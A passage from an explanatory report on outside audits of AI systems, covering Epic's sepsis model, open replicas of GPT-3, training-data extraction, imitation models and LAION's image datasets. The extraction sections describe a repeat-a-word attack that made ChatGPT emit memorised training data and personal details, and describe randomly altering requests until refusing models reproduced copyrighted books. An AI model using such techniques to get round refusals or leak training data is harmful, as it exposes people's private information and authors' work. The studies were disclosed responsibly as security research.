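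Earlier criticism may have played a part. Hospitals had used the model since 2018, and *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) cites a 2019 analysis of the model's accuracy in a regional health system. Researchers also presented a poster questioning the model's usefulness at a medical conference in May 2021, but that was also after February. Customers could have complained to Epic privately at any time, but this would have left no public record to compare with Epic's date.

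The critics had more opportunity to influence the new model's design than to influence Epic's decision to begin work on it. Epic released the new model about a year after the Michigan study, and two of the changes match the Michigan researchers' complaints or the evidence that followed. Sepsis-3 replaced the billing codes that Singh had criticised, and local training addressed the differences between hospitals. Epic did not credit the critics. It said doctors from leading healthcare organisations had helped it choose Sepsis-3, and that this definition had not existed when it developed the first model. Sepsis-3 appeared in 2016, after the years from which Epic took its training data but two years before it released the first model.

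Most plausibly, Epic had already planned a replacement and criticism affected what went into it. The evidence for that influence is mainly that the changes resemble the complaints, and a competent developer might have made the same changes anyway. The evidence is stronger for Microsoft, which referred to Gender Shades when it announced its improved software.

### Testing both versions on the same patients

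The best evidence on whether the redesign worked comes from Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. The team, which included Singh and Wong from the 2021 study, followed 227,091 encounters at four health systems just after each had switched to version 2. The old version kept running in the background, with its scores hidden from staff, so both versions scored the same patients.

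To compare the sites, Wong and colleagues set the threshold at each one so that version 2 caught 60% of sepsis cases.

| Health system | Encounters with sepsis | AUROC | False positive rate | Positive predictive value |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 0.82 | 17% | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 0.85 | 12% | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare, Georgia | 3.5% | 0.90 | 6% | 25% |
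| MetroHealth, Ohio | 1.8% | 0.92 | 4% | 20% |

Version 1's AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 across the same sites, and its positive predictive value ranged from 7% to 14%. Version 2 did better at every site and every threshold. Its AUROC was close to the 0.83 to 0.86 that Epic found in its own tests, so this time the vendor's figures were largely confirmed.

Some of the conditions favoured version 2. The researchers defined sepsis by Sepsis-3, which Epic had used to train version 2 but not version 1, and all four sites had tuned version 2 to their own patients. Staff also saw version 2's alerts, which might have prompted them to order the cultures and antibiotics that count towards a Sepsis-3 diagnosis. Wong and colleagues found no significant change in the sepsis rate after the switch, which makes this less of a concern. Dutta and colleagues avoided the problem by hiding the scores from staff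 at Mass General Brigham, and still measured an AUROC of 0.89 over 198,494 encounters.

Comparing the 0.63 from 2021 with the 0.82 to 0.92 from 2026 would exaggerate the improvement, because the later study included many emergency patients who soon went home and are easy to tell apart from people with sepsis. At Mass General Brigham, 68% of the encounters were emergency visits that ended without admission. Among emergency patients who were admitted, the AUROC was 0.75 instead of 0.89.

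The mix of patients may also explain much of the variation between sites. Version 2 did best at Emory and MetroHealth, where most sepsis began in the emergency department, and worse at the two sites that treat more complicated cases. The score needed to catch 60% of cases ranged from 14 at Michigan to 37 at Emory. Epic recommended starting with a threshold of 25, which would have caught fewer than 60% of cases at Michigan and more than 60% at Emory, though with more false alarms there than a threshold of 37.

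The new version seems to depend much less on doctors' suspicions. When Wong and colleagues counted only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture, the AUROC fell by 0.01 to 0.03, leaving it between 0.80 and 0.90. Dutta and colleagues also found little or no drop when they excluded scores after the first blood culture or intravenous antibiotics. But under the Sepsis-3 definition, the AUROC fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when they excluded scores after the first lactate test, although the average precision of the alerts rose. That exception matters because a lactate test was the first sign of suspicion in 47% of the sepsis cases that Kamran and colleagues studied.

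### Why most alerts are still wrong

The Michigan results show that a model can rank patients fairly well and still produce mostly false alarms. About 41 of every 1,000 encounters there involved sepsis. Version 2 flagged 60% of those (about 25) and 17% of the other 959 (about 163).

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Flagged | 25 | 163 | 188 |
| Not flagged | 16 | 796 | 812 |
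| Total | 41 | 959 | 1,000 |

Only 25 of the 188 flagged patients (13%) had sepsis. False alarms outnumbered correct alerts because patients without sepsis outnumbered those with it 23 to 1. For half the alerts to be correct, the model would have to flag no more than 25 of the 959 patients without sepsis, a false positive rate below 3%. The redesign still reduced the work, since staff would have had to check about 350 patients to find the same 25 at a positive predictive value of 7%, the lowest that version 1 had at any of the four sites.

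The table also omits some patients. On Epic's advice, the researchers discarded version 2's scores from the first hour of a visit if the patient had no blood count yet, because those scores were unreliable. At Michigan this removed 30% of the sepsis cases, or about 18 cases for every 1,000 encounters left in the table. If those cases count as missed, the model caught 42% of all sepsis cases rather than 60%. Doctors had probably already begun treating many of these patients, since the researchers' definition of sepsis required a culture and antibiotics.

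The table counts each patient once, but version 2 produces a new score every 15 minutes, and the median patient at Michigan had 93 scores. Wong and colleagues also counted each score above the threshold as a separate alert. By that count, staff at the four sites would have had to respond to 21 to 35 alerts to find one patient who developed sepsis in the next 12 hours. A hospital can silence repeat alerts for some hours, which reduces their number but does not make them more accurate.

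In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026), Tuttle, Maas and colleagues argue that counting by patient also makes the model look better than it is. They studied 31,951 hospitalisations at Tufts Medicine, a health system near Boston that had not trained version 2 on its own patients. In the usual kind of test, they took each patient's highest score in the eight hours before sepsis began or, for patients who never developed it, the highest score of the whole stay. The AUROC was 0.86. This method ignores earlier false alarms in patients who later develop sepsis. Short stays also helped the result, because patients without sepsis stayed for a median of only 4.7 hours, which left little time for a false alarm.

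Tuttle and colleagues then checked, at each hour of the stay, whether patients with higher recent scores were more likely to develop sepsis in the next eight hours. The average AUROC was 0.62, and there were about 24 false alerts for each true one. When they simulated silencing further alerts for eight hours after each alert, the AUROC fell to 0.53, probably because an early false alarm could suppress a later correct one.

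These figures should seriously concern a hospital that plans to interrupt doctors with every alert. They matter less if staff use the score to list patients to watch, since one warning at any point may then be enough. Tuttle and colleagues also expected local training to improve the results. At Mass General Brigham, which had trained the model locally, Dutta and colleagues found an AUROC of 0.84 for sepsis within eight hours of each score, though they pooled scores from all stages of the stay.

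Better prediction does not necessarily save lives. Cull and colleagues reported that the odds of dying from sepsis in hospital fell by 44% after one hospital introduced alerts from the original model. Dutta and colleagues caution that the alerts may have led staff to diagnose milder cases, which would lower the death rate even if no more patients survived. Neither Dutta's team nor Wong's measured whether version 2 reduced deaths.

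### The old version stays in use

Patel and colleagues reviewed 22 studies of Epic's prediction tools, with more than 2.3 million patients. The combined AUROC for the sepsis model was 0.65. Two other tools also fell short of Epic's figures. The tool for predicting readmission scored 0.70, compared with Epic's 0.73, and the tool for predicting the need for end-of-life care scored 0.76, compared with 0.89. But a tool that predicts when patients will deteriorate scored 0.79, almost the same as Epic's 0.80.

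Epic replied in TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance* that most of the studies had tested its first-generation models. It cited Wong and colleagues' 2026 study as independent validation of the current sepsis model. The reply is accurate for sepsis, since all three sepsis studies in the review had tested version 1, but many hospitals were still using that version.

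In May 2025, Epic reported that 125 healthcare organisations were using version 1 and 78 were using version 2. By August, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals had version 2, but more than 100 organisations still used version 1, three years after Epic released its replacement. Michigan Medicine used version 1 to trigger its sepsis alerts until it adopted version 2 in November 2024, more than three years after its own researchers had published their criticism.

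Harris Health, which runs public hospitals in Houston, began using version 1 of the model in December 2022, after version 2 had come out. Ostermayer and colleagues examined 145,885 emergency visits there in 2023. In their main analysis, which looked for sepsis within six hours of an alert, the model flagged only 14.7% of sepsis cases, and 7.6% of its alerts were correct. Over the whole hospital stay it flagged 41% of cases, but half of those alerts came after sepsis had begun.

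Switching to version 2 takes work that a vendor cannot do alone. Before Mass General Brigham could test it, staff had to match each of the model's inputs to the hospitals' records and train the model on past patients. They then ran it for more than five months without showing anyone the scores. A hospital with few data specialists may put off this work, particularly if the old model still runs and nobody has measured how many cases it misses.

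## Open copies of GPT-3 and what they revealed

OpenAI introduced GPT-3, a language model, in 2020. A language model estimates which token (a word or part of a word) is likely to come next in a text, and writes by adding one token at a time. OpenAI published GPT-3's size and design and outlined its training data, but it kept the data and weights secret and sold access through an API.

The hospitals that tested Epic's sepsis model could compare its scores with their own patients' records. But if GPT-3 produced a stereotype or a stranger's phone number, its users could not search the training data for the cause. Some researchers therefore built open models of the same kind, whose workings they could examine.

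### The copies and what they cost

Outsiders had already copied GPT-3's predecessor, GPT-2. When OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019, it described the design but withheld the largest version, which had 1.5 billion parameters (or weights), because it feared people would use it to mass-produce deceptive text. It released progressively larger versions over the year but never released the training data, which it had collected by following links posted on Reddit.

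That August, two master's students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published their own model of the same size. In *OpenGPT-2*, they and their colleagues said they wanted others to be able to build on their model, and pointed out that OpenAI's strategy of delaying release relied on its model being hard to replicate. The copy used an estimated $50,000 of free cloud computing from Google, according to Analytics India Magazine's *OpenAI’s Strategy Questioned As Grad Students Recreate The Infamous GPT-2*.

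Another student, Connor Leahy, had trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model earlier that summer. In *Replicating GPT2–1.5B*, he complained mostly about the poor documentation for Google's chips. In *Addendum*, he conceded that his model was weaker than OpenAI's and explained that he had decided not to release it because he thought even a poor model might help someone make a better one.

In 2020 Leahy co-founded EleutherAI, a group of volunteers who set out to build an open equivalent of GPT-3. They relied on donated computing and assembled the Pile, a large public collection of English text, as training data. Their largest model in this series, GPT-NeoX-20B, had 20 billion parameters, compared with GPT-3's 175 billion. *Open AI in the Wild* (Lee, Howison and colleagues, 2026) credits EleutherAI with being the first to call a language model "open source", because it released the code and data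 along with the weights.

Meta matched GPT-3's full size in May 2022 with OPT-175B. Zhang, Roller and colleagues (2022) argued in *OPT* that researchers could make little progress on bias and toxicity while only a few rich laboratories had full access to such models. They largely followed the design in OpenAI's paper but had to assemble their own data, including parts of the Pile and a large collection of Reddit comments. Training took about two months on 992 specialised chips, and hardware failures forced at least 35 manual restarts. Zhang and colleagues estimated the model's carbon emissions at 75 tons, or roughly double that with trial runs and downtime included, compared with an outside estimate of 500 tons for GPT-3. Anyone could download the versions with up to 66 billion parameters, but researchers had to apply for the largest.

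Two months later BigScience, an international collaboration of researchers, released BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters. It was meant to be multilingual, whereas GPT-3 and OPT had been trained mainly on English text. French research agencies supplied supercomputer time that BigScience valued at about €3 million.

### OPT's toxicity and stereotyping beside GPT-3's

Zhang and colleagues ran several tests of bias on OPT-175B and GPT-3, which they reached through OpenAI's API. In one test, they gave the models 10,000 sentence openings and collected 25 short continuations of each. OPT's continuations were toxic more often than GPT-3's, and both models produced more toxic text when the opening was toxic.

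The stereotyping tests used two sets of sentences, CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet, to measure how often each model favoured the stereotyped version of a sentence over an alternative. A model with no preference would score 50%.

| | GPT-3 | OPT-175B |
|---|---:|---:|
| CrowS-Pairs, overall | 67.2% | 69.5% |
| CrowS-Pairs, race | 64.7% | 68.6% |
| CrowS-Pairs, gender | 62.6% | 65.7% |
| CrowS-Pairs, religion | 73.3% | 68.6% |
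| StereoSet, overall | 60.8% | 59.9% |

OPT and GPT-3 had similar scores, and each did worse on one of the two tests. OPT was much better than GPT-3 at recognising racist and sexist statements. Zhang and colleagues suspected that the Reddit comments in its training data explained both this ability and its toxic output, because a model trained on unmoderated arguments can learn both to recognise abuse and to produce it.

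They also suspected that OpenAI's API included safety controls that were not part of the original GPT-3. In that case the two models might have been equally toxic without the controls, whereas if the Reddit comments caused the difference, GPT-3 itself was less toxic. Nobody outside OpenAI could tell which explanation was right, so OPT's toxicity rate could not replace a measurement of GPT-3's.

Building the copy also let Zhang and colleagues check some of OpenAI's published results. On most of the 16 standard tests of language ability, OPT performed about as well as OpenAI had reported for GPT-3. But on one reading test, they could not reproduce GPT-3's reported score even when they ran GPT-3 itself, probably because OpenAI had run the test differently.

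### Retraining a model to find the cause of a bias

OPT's weights let researchers inspect the finished model, but not follow how its behaviour had developed. EleutherAI designed *Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) so that researchers could study that development. The team trained 16 models on the Pile, two at each of eight sizes, and recorded the exact order in which the models received the text. They also saved checkpoints, which are copies of a model at successive stages of training.

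| | Largest model (parameters) | Checkpoints available at every size |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-Neo family (EleutherAI) | 20 billion | 30 |
| OPT (Meta) | 175 billion | 2 |
| BLOOM (BigScience) | 176 billion | 8 |
| Pythia (EleutherAI) | 12 billion | 154 |

With these records, Biderman and colleagues could run an experiment on the cause of gender bias. They took a checkpoint from shortly before the end of training, replaced masculine pronouns with feminine ones in the remaining 7% of the text, and reran the rest of the training. The text was otherwise identical and in the same order, so they could attribute any difference from the original model to the pronouns. They could not have done this by comparing two models trained on different datasets, because the datasets would have differed in many other ways.

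The retrained models made fewer stereotyped choices when matching pronouns to occupations. The largest of the four, with 6.9 billion parameters, went from favouring stereotypes to favouring their opposite. Scores on CrowS-Pairs also fell, but they fluctuated so much during training that Biderman and colleagues questioned the test's reliability. The models still predicted text almost as well as before. Pronoun frequency is therefore one cause of measured gender bias in Pythia, and probably in GPT-3, which also learned from large amounts of ordinary text. However, no one could repeat the experiment on GPT-3 to find out how much pronoun frequency contributed.

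Biderman and colleagues also traced memorised text to its place in the training data. They gave a model the first 32 tokens of a training passage and checked whether it produced the next 32 exactly. The memorised passages were spread evenly through the training rather than concentrated near the end, so a developer cannot keep sensitive text from being memorised by putting it first. Someone testing GPT-3 through the API might have noticed it reproducing a passage, but could not have learned when the passage had appeared in its training.

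### Recovering ChatGPT's training data

OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022. It kept the model's training data secret, as it had with GPT-3, and gave the model further training, known as post-training, to make it converse, follow instructions and decline some requests. In 2023 a team that included several researchers at Google DeepMind, a competitor, used open models and open data to show that ChatGPT had memorised far more text than it appeared to have.

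Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, started with nine open models, including four versions of Pythia, because they could check those models' output against the real training data. They prompted each model with random scraps of Wikipedia until it had written a billion tokens, then searched for runs of 50 tokens (roughly 40 words) that appeared in both the output and the training data. To make sure such matches were not coincidences, they looked at news articles written after the datasets were compiled. Apart from quotations, none shared more than 25 tokens in a row with the datasets, so they doubled that length to be safe.

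Between 0.2% and 1.4% of the open models' output was memorised, and each model yielded hundreds of thousands or millions of different memorised passages. Earlier researchers had confirmed only about 600 from GPT-2 because they had to check each one by searching the web. The earlier attacks already worked, but no one had been able to verify their results on a large scale.

Nasr and colleagues could not search training data that companies kept secret, so they combined four public datasets, including the Pile, into nine terabytes of web text and searched that instead. If a long passage of a model's output exactly matched this text, it almost certainly came from the training data. The method gives only a minimum for how much a model memorised, because the model could also have memorised text missing from the collection. When the researchers searched Google by hand for 494 samples of ChatGPT's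 output, they found matches for 150, while their own collection contained matches for only 70.

Only 0.02% of ChatGPT's output matched the collection when the researchers used ordinary prompts, which made the model look safe. They then found that asking it to repeat certain words endlessly could make it stop behaving like a chatbot and produce unrelated text, some of it copied from its training data. This raised the share of matching output about 150-fold. For $200 in API fees, they recovered more than 10,000 different passages, the longest over 4,000 characters. These included paragraphs from novels, whole poems, computer code and people's contact details. In a sample of 15,000 outputs, 16.9% contained memorised personal information.

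A further test showed that post-training had hidden the memorised text without removing it. Nasr and colleagues gave ChatGPT the beginnings of 1,000 passages it had already reproduced. It completed only 3.5% of them, while a related OpenAI model with less conversational training completed 75%.

The open models were a better guide to whether ChatGPT had memorised text than a straightforward test of ChatGPT itself. Every open model had memorised a noticeable amount, which made ChatGPT's apparent rate of almost zero suspicious. But the open models were less reliable for estimating how much text could be extracted in total. Nasr and colleagues suggested that someone willing to pay for more queries might extract about a gigabyte of training data from ChatGPT. They assumed that its output of new passages would tail off as it did for one of EleutherAI's models, and they had no way to check this.

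### OpenAI's response

*Extracting Training Data from ChatGPT*, the researchers' own account for general readers, explains how they came across the flaw. On 11 July 2023, while doing other work, one of them noticed that ChatGPT behaved strangely when told to repeat a word. They didn't understand why until 31 July, when they found long stretches of its output in the Pile. They sent OpenAI a draft on 30 August and waited 90 days before publishing on 28 November.

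OpenAI worked with the researchers on a fix. After publication, ChatGPT refused the request when a reporter tried the technique for 404 Media's *Google Researchers’ Attack Prompts ChatGPT to Reveal Its Training Data*. ChatGPT also began to warn users that such requests might break its rules, according to 404 Media's *Asking ChatGPT to Repeat Words ‘Forever’ Is Now a Terms of Service Violation*. Neowin's *Asking ChatGPT to repeat a word may now be a violation of its terms* noted that OpenAI's written terms did not explicitly prohibit such requests. The study almost certainly caused this change, because it is hard to think of another reason to block such an odd request.

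But the fix was narrow. The researchers distinguish an exploit, one way of taking advantage of a flaw, from the vulnerability, the flaw itself. Blocking repeated words stops the exploit but leaves the memorised text in the model, where another technique might reach it. A peer-reviewed version of the study, *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from Aligned, Production Language Models* (Nasr, Rando and colleagues, 2025), again emphasised the limits of existing safeguards.

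### Whole books from commercial models

Later work used an open-weight model, whose weights anyone may download, to decide what to look for in commercial models. In 2025 A. Feder Cooper and colleagues showed that Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised some copyrighted books and could reproduce them almost in full. In *Extracting books from production language models* (2026), Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues then tried to extract mostly the same books from four commercial models, with only black-box access.

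The researchers gave each model the opening of a book, asked it to continue word for word, and kept asking for more. Two of the models refused at first, so they submitted many randomly altered versions of the request until one worked. They then measured how much of the book each model reproduced, counting only long passages nearly identical to the original. The table shows their best results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*.

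| Model | Altered requests before one worked | Share of the book recovered |
|---|---:|---:|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Anthropic) | 258 | 95.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | None needed | 76.8% |
| Grok 3 (xAI) | None needed | 70.3% |
| GPT-4.1 (OpenAI) | 5,179 | 4.0% |

GPT-4.1 refused to continue after the first chapter. OpenAI's safeguards may have improved since 2023, but a refusal does not show that the rest of the book is absent from the model, as the earlier study of ChatGPT had demonstrated. Ahmed and colleagues also warn against using these figures to rank the companies, because they used different settings for each model. Harry Potter was not typical either. The researchers tried 11 copyrighted books, chosen mainly because Llama had memorised them, and most attempts recovered no more than 10% of the text.

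The researchers notified all four companies on 9 September 2025, and all but xAI acknowledged the message. By late November, Anthropic had removed Claude 3.7 Sonnet from its chat service, but companies routinely retire old models, so the warning may not have been the reason. When the 90 days ended in December, the technique still worked on some systems.

Such findings may matter in court. Judges in two American copyright cases held that training on books can be lawful, and noted that the authors who sued had not shown that the models reproduced substantial parts of their work. A German court ruled against OpenAI, finding that both a model's output and the text memorised inside it can be infringing copies. That ruling was under appeal when Ahmed and colleagues published.

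### Imitating the answers

Most researchers could not train a model of GPT-3's size, but they seemed able to copy ChatGPT more cheaply by collecting its answers and training a small open model to produce similar ones. This was a form of the distillation that Tan and colleagues had applied to COMPAS. Several such models appeared in early 2023, and the developers of one, Vicuna, claimed that it had 90% of ChatGPT's quality.

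In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) built their own imitations of ChatGPT by training models with up to 13 billion parameters on its answers. In blind comparisons, crowdworkers rated about 70% of the best imitation's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. But on tests of factual knowledge, coding and problem-solving, the imitations did no better than the same models before this training, and sometimes worse. Training on more of ChatGPT's answers didn't improve the results, but starting from a larger model did.

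The imitations had learned ChatGPT's style. When asked a technical question about machine learning, one of them produced an opening summary, a list of differences and a conclusion, as ChatGPT did, but its explanation was completely wrong. Crowdworkers who did not know the subject could easily miss the error.

Imitating ChatGPT on a narrow task worked much better than imitating it in general. A model trained on about 6,000 ChatGPT answers to one type of factual question came close to ChatGPT's accuracy on questions of that type. An outsider might therefore imitate a product well enough to study one task, but a general imitation, even a fluent one, would be poor evidence about the original's knowledge or errors.

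Techniques have improved since 2023, and small models can now learn to solve hard problems from the written reasoning of larger ones. It is less clear whether they learn to reason in the same way. *Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?* (2026) compared how much models reasoned about different problems with how long people took to solve them. The large model DeepSeek-R1 showed a pattern similar to people's. Smaller models trained on its outputs resembled neither R1 nor people, and matched people less well than before that training.

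A model's biases can also change when it is trained on another model's outputs. In *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026), models trained this way gave stereotyped responses to 10.5% of ordinary prompts, compared with 4.9% for standard versions, while toxicity rose only from 17.7% to 20.3%. This comparison leaves out the larger model they learned from, so the extra stereotyping may have come from that model or from the copying. An auditor who found a bias in an imitation would have the same difficulty telling whether it came from the original model.

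*Extracting alignment data in open models* (2025) argues that if a model recites its training data, any model that learns from its outputs will be exposed to that data too. An imitation might therefore contain some of the original's undisclosed training data, though outsiders would need some way to recognise it.

### When a finding carries over

A copy is most useful for discovering that something can happen, but it is much harder to infer from a copy how often it happens. Nasr and colleagues found memorisation in every language model they studied, whoever had built it, which gave outsiders good reason to look for it in ChatGPT. Mistral 7B and Falcon 7B are about the same size and similarly accurate, yet the share of memorised text in Mistral's output was more than seven times as high as in Falcon's. The choice of datasets the researchers searched may explain some of that gap, but probably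 not all of it.

Larger models in the same family usually recited more of their training data, and some effects hardly appeared in small models. In Pythia, accuracy on factual questions came to depend on how often the relevant names appeared in the training data, but mainly in models with at least 2.8 billion parameters. Researchers with only the smaller models would have missed this, and those with only open copies may likewise miss effects that appear only in much larger models.

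Post-training is a greater obstacle because companies disclose so little about it. It can make a product safer than its copies in everyday use while leaving a flaw that a different kind of prompt exposes. Attacks may not carry over either. Repeating a word also disrupted LLaMA, an open-weight model from Meta, but did not make it emit training data. The book study avoided most of these problems by using Llama only to choose the books and measuring the commercial models directly.

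### How open a model must be

*How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) argues that closed models are unsuitable for most research on how language models behave. Companies change their products, so a result may not hold a few months later. On one test of recognising prime numbers, the accuracy of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 varied by up to 60% between their March and June 2023 versions. Companies also withdraw models. *The benefits of open-source AI* (Blankvoort, 2026) reports that nearly a hundred papers that had used Codex, OpenAI's model for writing code, became impossible to reproduce when the company announced in March 2023 that it would discontinue the model.

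Even a stable product may be misleading, because it usually combines a language model with hidden instructions, filters, web search or other software. If it answers well, the user cannot tell which part was responsible. The text output also leaves out much of what the model has computed. For example, a doctor who receives a diagnosis from a chatbot may want to know what probability the model assigned to it. The doctor can ask the chatbot for a percentage, but that number may not match the probabilities inside the model.

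Michaelov and colleagues conclude that researchers should use open-weight models wherever possible, and that reviewers should reject papers that draw unjustified conclusions from closed ones. This is sound advice for studying language models in general, but it applies less to holding a company to account, which requires examining the product people actually use. Michaelov and colleagues do accept closed models for studying harms caused by deployed systems and for showing that something is possible, as the extraction studies did. An auditor may also want to measure the changes between versions that would spoil a scientific comparison, as in the re-test that followed Gender Shades.

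To answer questions about training, researchers need a fully open model, released with its data and training code as well as its weights. Michaelov and colleagues list Pythia, the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo, and Hugging Face's SmolLM as the most open models, and all three also come with checkpoints. Researchers can use them to trace a memorised sentence to its source, check whether a test's questions were in the training data, or retrain a model on altered text, as Biderman and colleagues did. Developers sometimes call a model open source even though it allows none of this, a practice critics call open-washing.

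The main remaining obstacle is computing power. Lee and colleagues cite researchers who argue that even the most open releases leave development to those with data centres. Small experiments, at least, have become very cheap. Willison (2026) quotes an estimate by Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, that GPT-2 cost about $43,000 to train in 2019 and that a model that scores slightly higher on a set of 22 tests can now be trained in three hours for $73. Public projects in the United States and Europe also give researchers free remote access to the internals of larger, widely used open-weight models.

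### Whether the copies changed what OpenAI disclosed

OpenAI released the full GPT-2 in November 2019, less than three months after the Brown students published their copy, but the copy did not prompt the decision. Shortly before the students' announcement, OpenAI's *GPT-2 6-month follow-up* said that the company planned to release the model within a few months unless misuse or a partner's findings changed its mind. *GPT-2 1.5B release* acknowledged that larger models had appeared in the meantime and said that OpenAI had kept to its original plan. At most, the copy made it pointless to withhold the model any longer.

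OPT and BLOOM had no visible effect on how much OpenAI disclosed. OpenAI never published GPT-3's weights, and in 2023 it disclosed even less about GPT-4, citing competition. OPT had shown how closely another company could follow a published design, but OpenAI did not mention OPT or any other copy.

In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2, but kept their training data secret. By then Meta, DeepSeek and others were giving away capable models that competed for the same users. That competition is a more likely reason for the release than any copy made for research.

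Outsiders have learned more about secret training data by extracting it than by persuading companies to publish it. The Israeli company AI21 Labs described its commercial model Jurassic-1 in a 2021 paper that discussed the Pile at length but did not say the model had been trained on it. Biderman and colleagues report that they discovered it had been by extracting data through the company's API, and that the model's developers then confirmed it privately.

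## LAION: rebuilding a secret training set

In early 2021 OpenAI introduced CLIP, a model that scores how well text describes an image. Anyone could download the trained model, but OpenAI kept its training data secret, which consisted of 400 million images, each paired with English text. EleutherAI had already built a public substitute for GPT-3's training text, and a volunteer group called LAION set out to do the same for CLIP's images. LAION, short for Large-scale Artificial Intelligence Open Network, is a German non-profit.

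OpenAI only outlined how it built its dataset. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) explains that the company searched for image-text pairs whose text matched one of about 500,000 queries and took up to 20,000 pairs for each query, which kept popular subjects from dominating. Birhane, Prabhu and Kahembwe (2021) report in *Multimodal datasets* that the text was usually an image's title and description. One of the dataset's creators had revealed this in reply to a question on the code-sharing site GitHub.

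### Building the open counterpart

*LAION-400M* (Schuhmann, Vencu and colleagues, 2021) describes how LAION started with Common Crawl, a non-profit archive of the web, and collected images that had alt-text, a description for people who cannot see the picture. LAION removed duplicates, very small images and descriptions of fewer than five characters. Much of what remained was useless, because website owners often fill alt-text with file names or search keywords.

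LAION used CLIP itself to find the descriptions that fitted. CLIP turns an image into a list of several hundred numbers and a text into another list of the same length. The similarity of the two lists, *a* and *b*, is the cosine of the angle between them:

Similarity = (*a* · *b*) ÷ (|*a*| × |*b*|)

For the short lists (3, 4) and (4, 3), this gives (12 + 12) ÷ (5 × 5) = 0.96. Real images and captions score far lower, and even accurate captions often fall below 0.3. After looking at examples, LAION chose 0.3 as its threshold and discarded every pair that scored less. This left 413 million pairs, which it released in 2021 as LAION-400M. The release contained links to the images rather than the images themselves, and a tool for downloading them.

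LAION-5B followed in 2022 with 5.85 billion pairs and a slightly lower threshold of 0.28 for the English ones. Stability AI, the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion, was one of its sponsors. Stable Diffusion and its competitor Midjourney were trained on parts of the dataset.

### How CLIP's associations pass through the filter

A CLIP-based filter can rank a false caption that fits CLIP's associations above a true one that doesn't. Birhane and colleagues tested this with two captions of their own for a portrait of the American astronaut Eileen Collins.

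| Caption | Similarity | Result at a threshold of 0.3 |
|---|---:|---|
| An astronaut with the American flag | 0.28 | Discarded |
| A smiling housewife in an orange jumpsuit, with the American flag | 0.31 | Kept |

If both captions had been on the web, the filter would have kept the one describing Collins as a housewife for training and discarded the one describing her as an astronaut. An accurate caption for Barack Obama's official portrait scored below 0.3, while one repeating the conspiracy theory that he was born in Kenya scored above it. Birhane and colleagues wrote these captions to provoke errors, so the examples show that the filter can make such mistakes but not how often it does.

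Hong, Kohno and colleagues (2024), in *Who's in and who's out?*, measured the filter's effect on real data. They took 12.8 million image-text pairs from CommonPool, a later dataset built much like LAION-5B, and kept the 30% with the highest CLIP scores. About 36% of the captions were in English before filtering, and 48% of those passed, which implies that English made up roughly 57% of the captions afterwards. Captions with words such as "lesbian" or "transgender" passed less often than captions that mentioned other identities. Among pictures of a single face, there were 42% more men than women before filtering and 64% more afterwards.

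The researchers guessed gender with Rekognition, the Amazon software that did worst in the Gender Shades re-test, but a second method gave a similar result. They could not tell whether CLIP itself is biased against a group or whether websites about that group have poorer captions. Either way, a model trained on the filtered data will get fewer examples of the group. A replica can avoid this problem. Hong and colleagues mention another team that rebuilt CLIP's data by reconstructing OpenAI's search queries.

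### Pornography and slurs in LAION-400M

LAION-400M came with a website where anyone could search the images. In September 2021 Birhane and colleagues entered ordinary words such as "Asian", "Latina" and "aunty", and the site returned pictures from pornographic websites, including scenes of rape. But the search tool also relied on CLIP, which might have ranked such images at the top. The researchers therefore searched the captions directly for three words and counted how many matching entries also had a sexual term in the caption or web address.

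| Word in caption | Captions | Share with a sexual term | Share of those that LAION had marked unsafe |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Desi (South Asian) | 34,516 | 34% | 1% |
| Latina | 37,769 | 28% | 9% |
| Nun | 16,766 | 16% | 10% |

LAION had estimated that less than 1% of the whole dataset was unsuitable for viewing at work. These counts suggest that its detector missed a great deal, but they are rough. The list of sexual terms included "hot" and "adult", and a simple search for "hot" also finds "photo", a common word in image addresses. This may explain some of the entries that LAION's detector passed.

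The audit also found racist and ethnic slurs, some attached to harmless pictures. The researchers reported nausea and headaches from the work. They did it away from their offices so that colleagues would not see the images.

### Hateful text in the larger dataset

Some developers believed that a large enough dataset would make up for bad entries. In *On Hate Scaling Laws For Data-Swamps*, Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues (2023) tested whether LAION-5B was any cleaner than the smaller LAION-400M. They randomly sampled 3.2 million captions from LAION-400M and 12.8 million from the 2.3 billion English image-caption pairs in LAION-5B. They used a program to score each caption for hateful, targeted and aggressive language.

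It flagged 0.298% of the captions from the smaller dataset and 0.344% from the larger one, a rise of about 15%. Birhane and colleagues reported the increase as 12% because they compared the highest plausible rate for the smaller dataset with the lowest for the larger one. At the two measured rates, it would flag about 1.2 million captions in the full smaller dataset and 8 million in the full larger one.

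The program misjudged some captions, such as a plea for readers to tell a man to burn his trousers, which it rated as probably aggressive. Such errors would affect both datasets, so they probably don't explain the difference. Size may not explain it either, because LAION had also lowered the similarity threshold from 0.3 to 0.28. The researchers suggested that this change and the use of lower-quality parts of the web were possible causes. Their result undermines the idea that more data dilutes the bad entries, but it doesn't show that growth alone makes a dataset worse.

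### Links to child sexual abuse material

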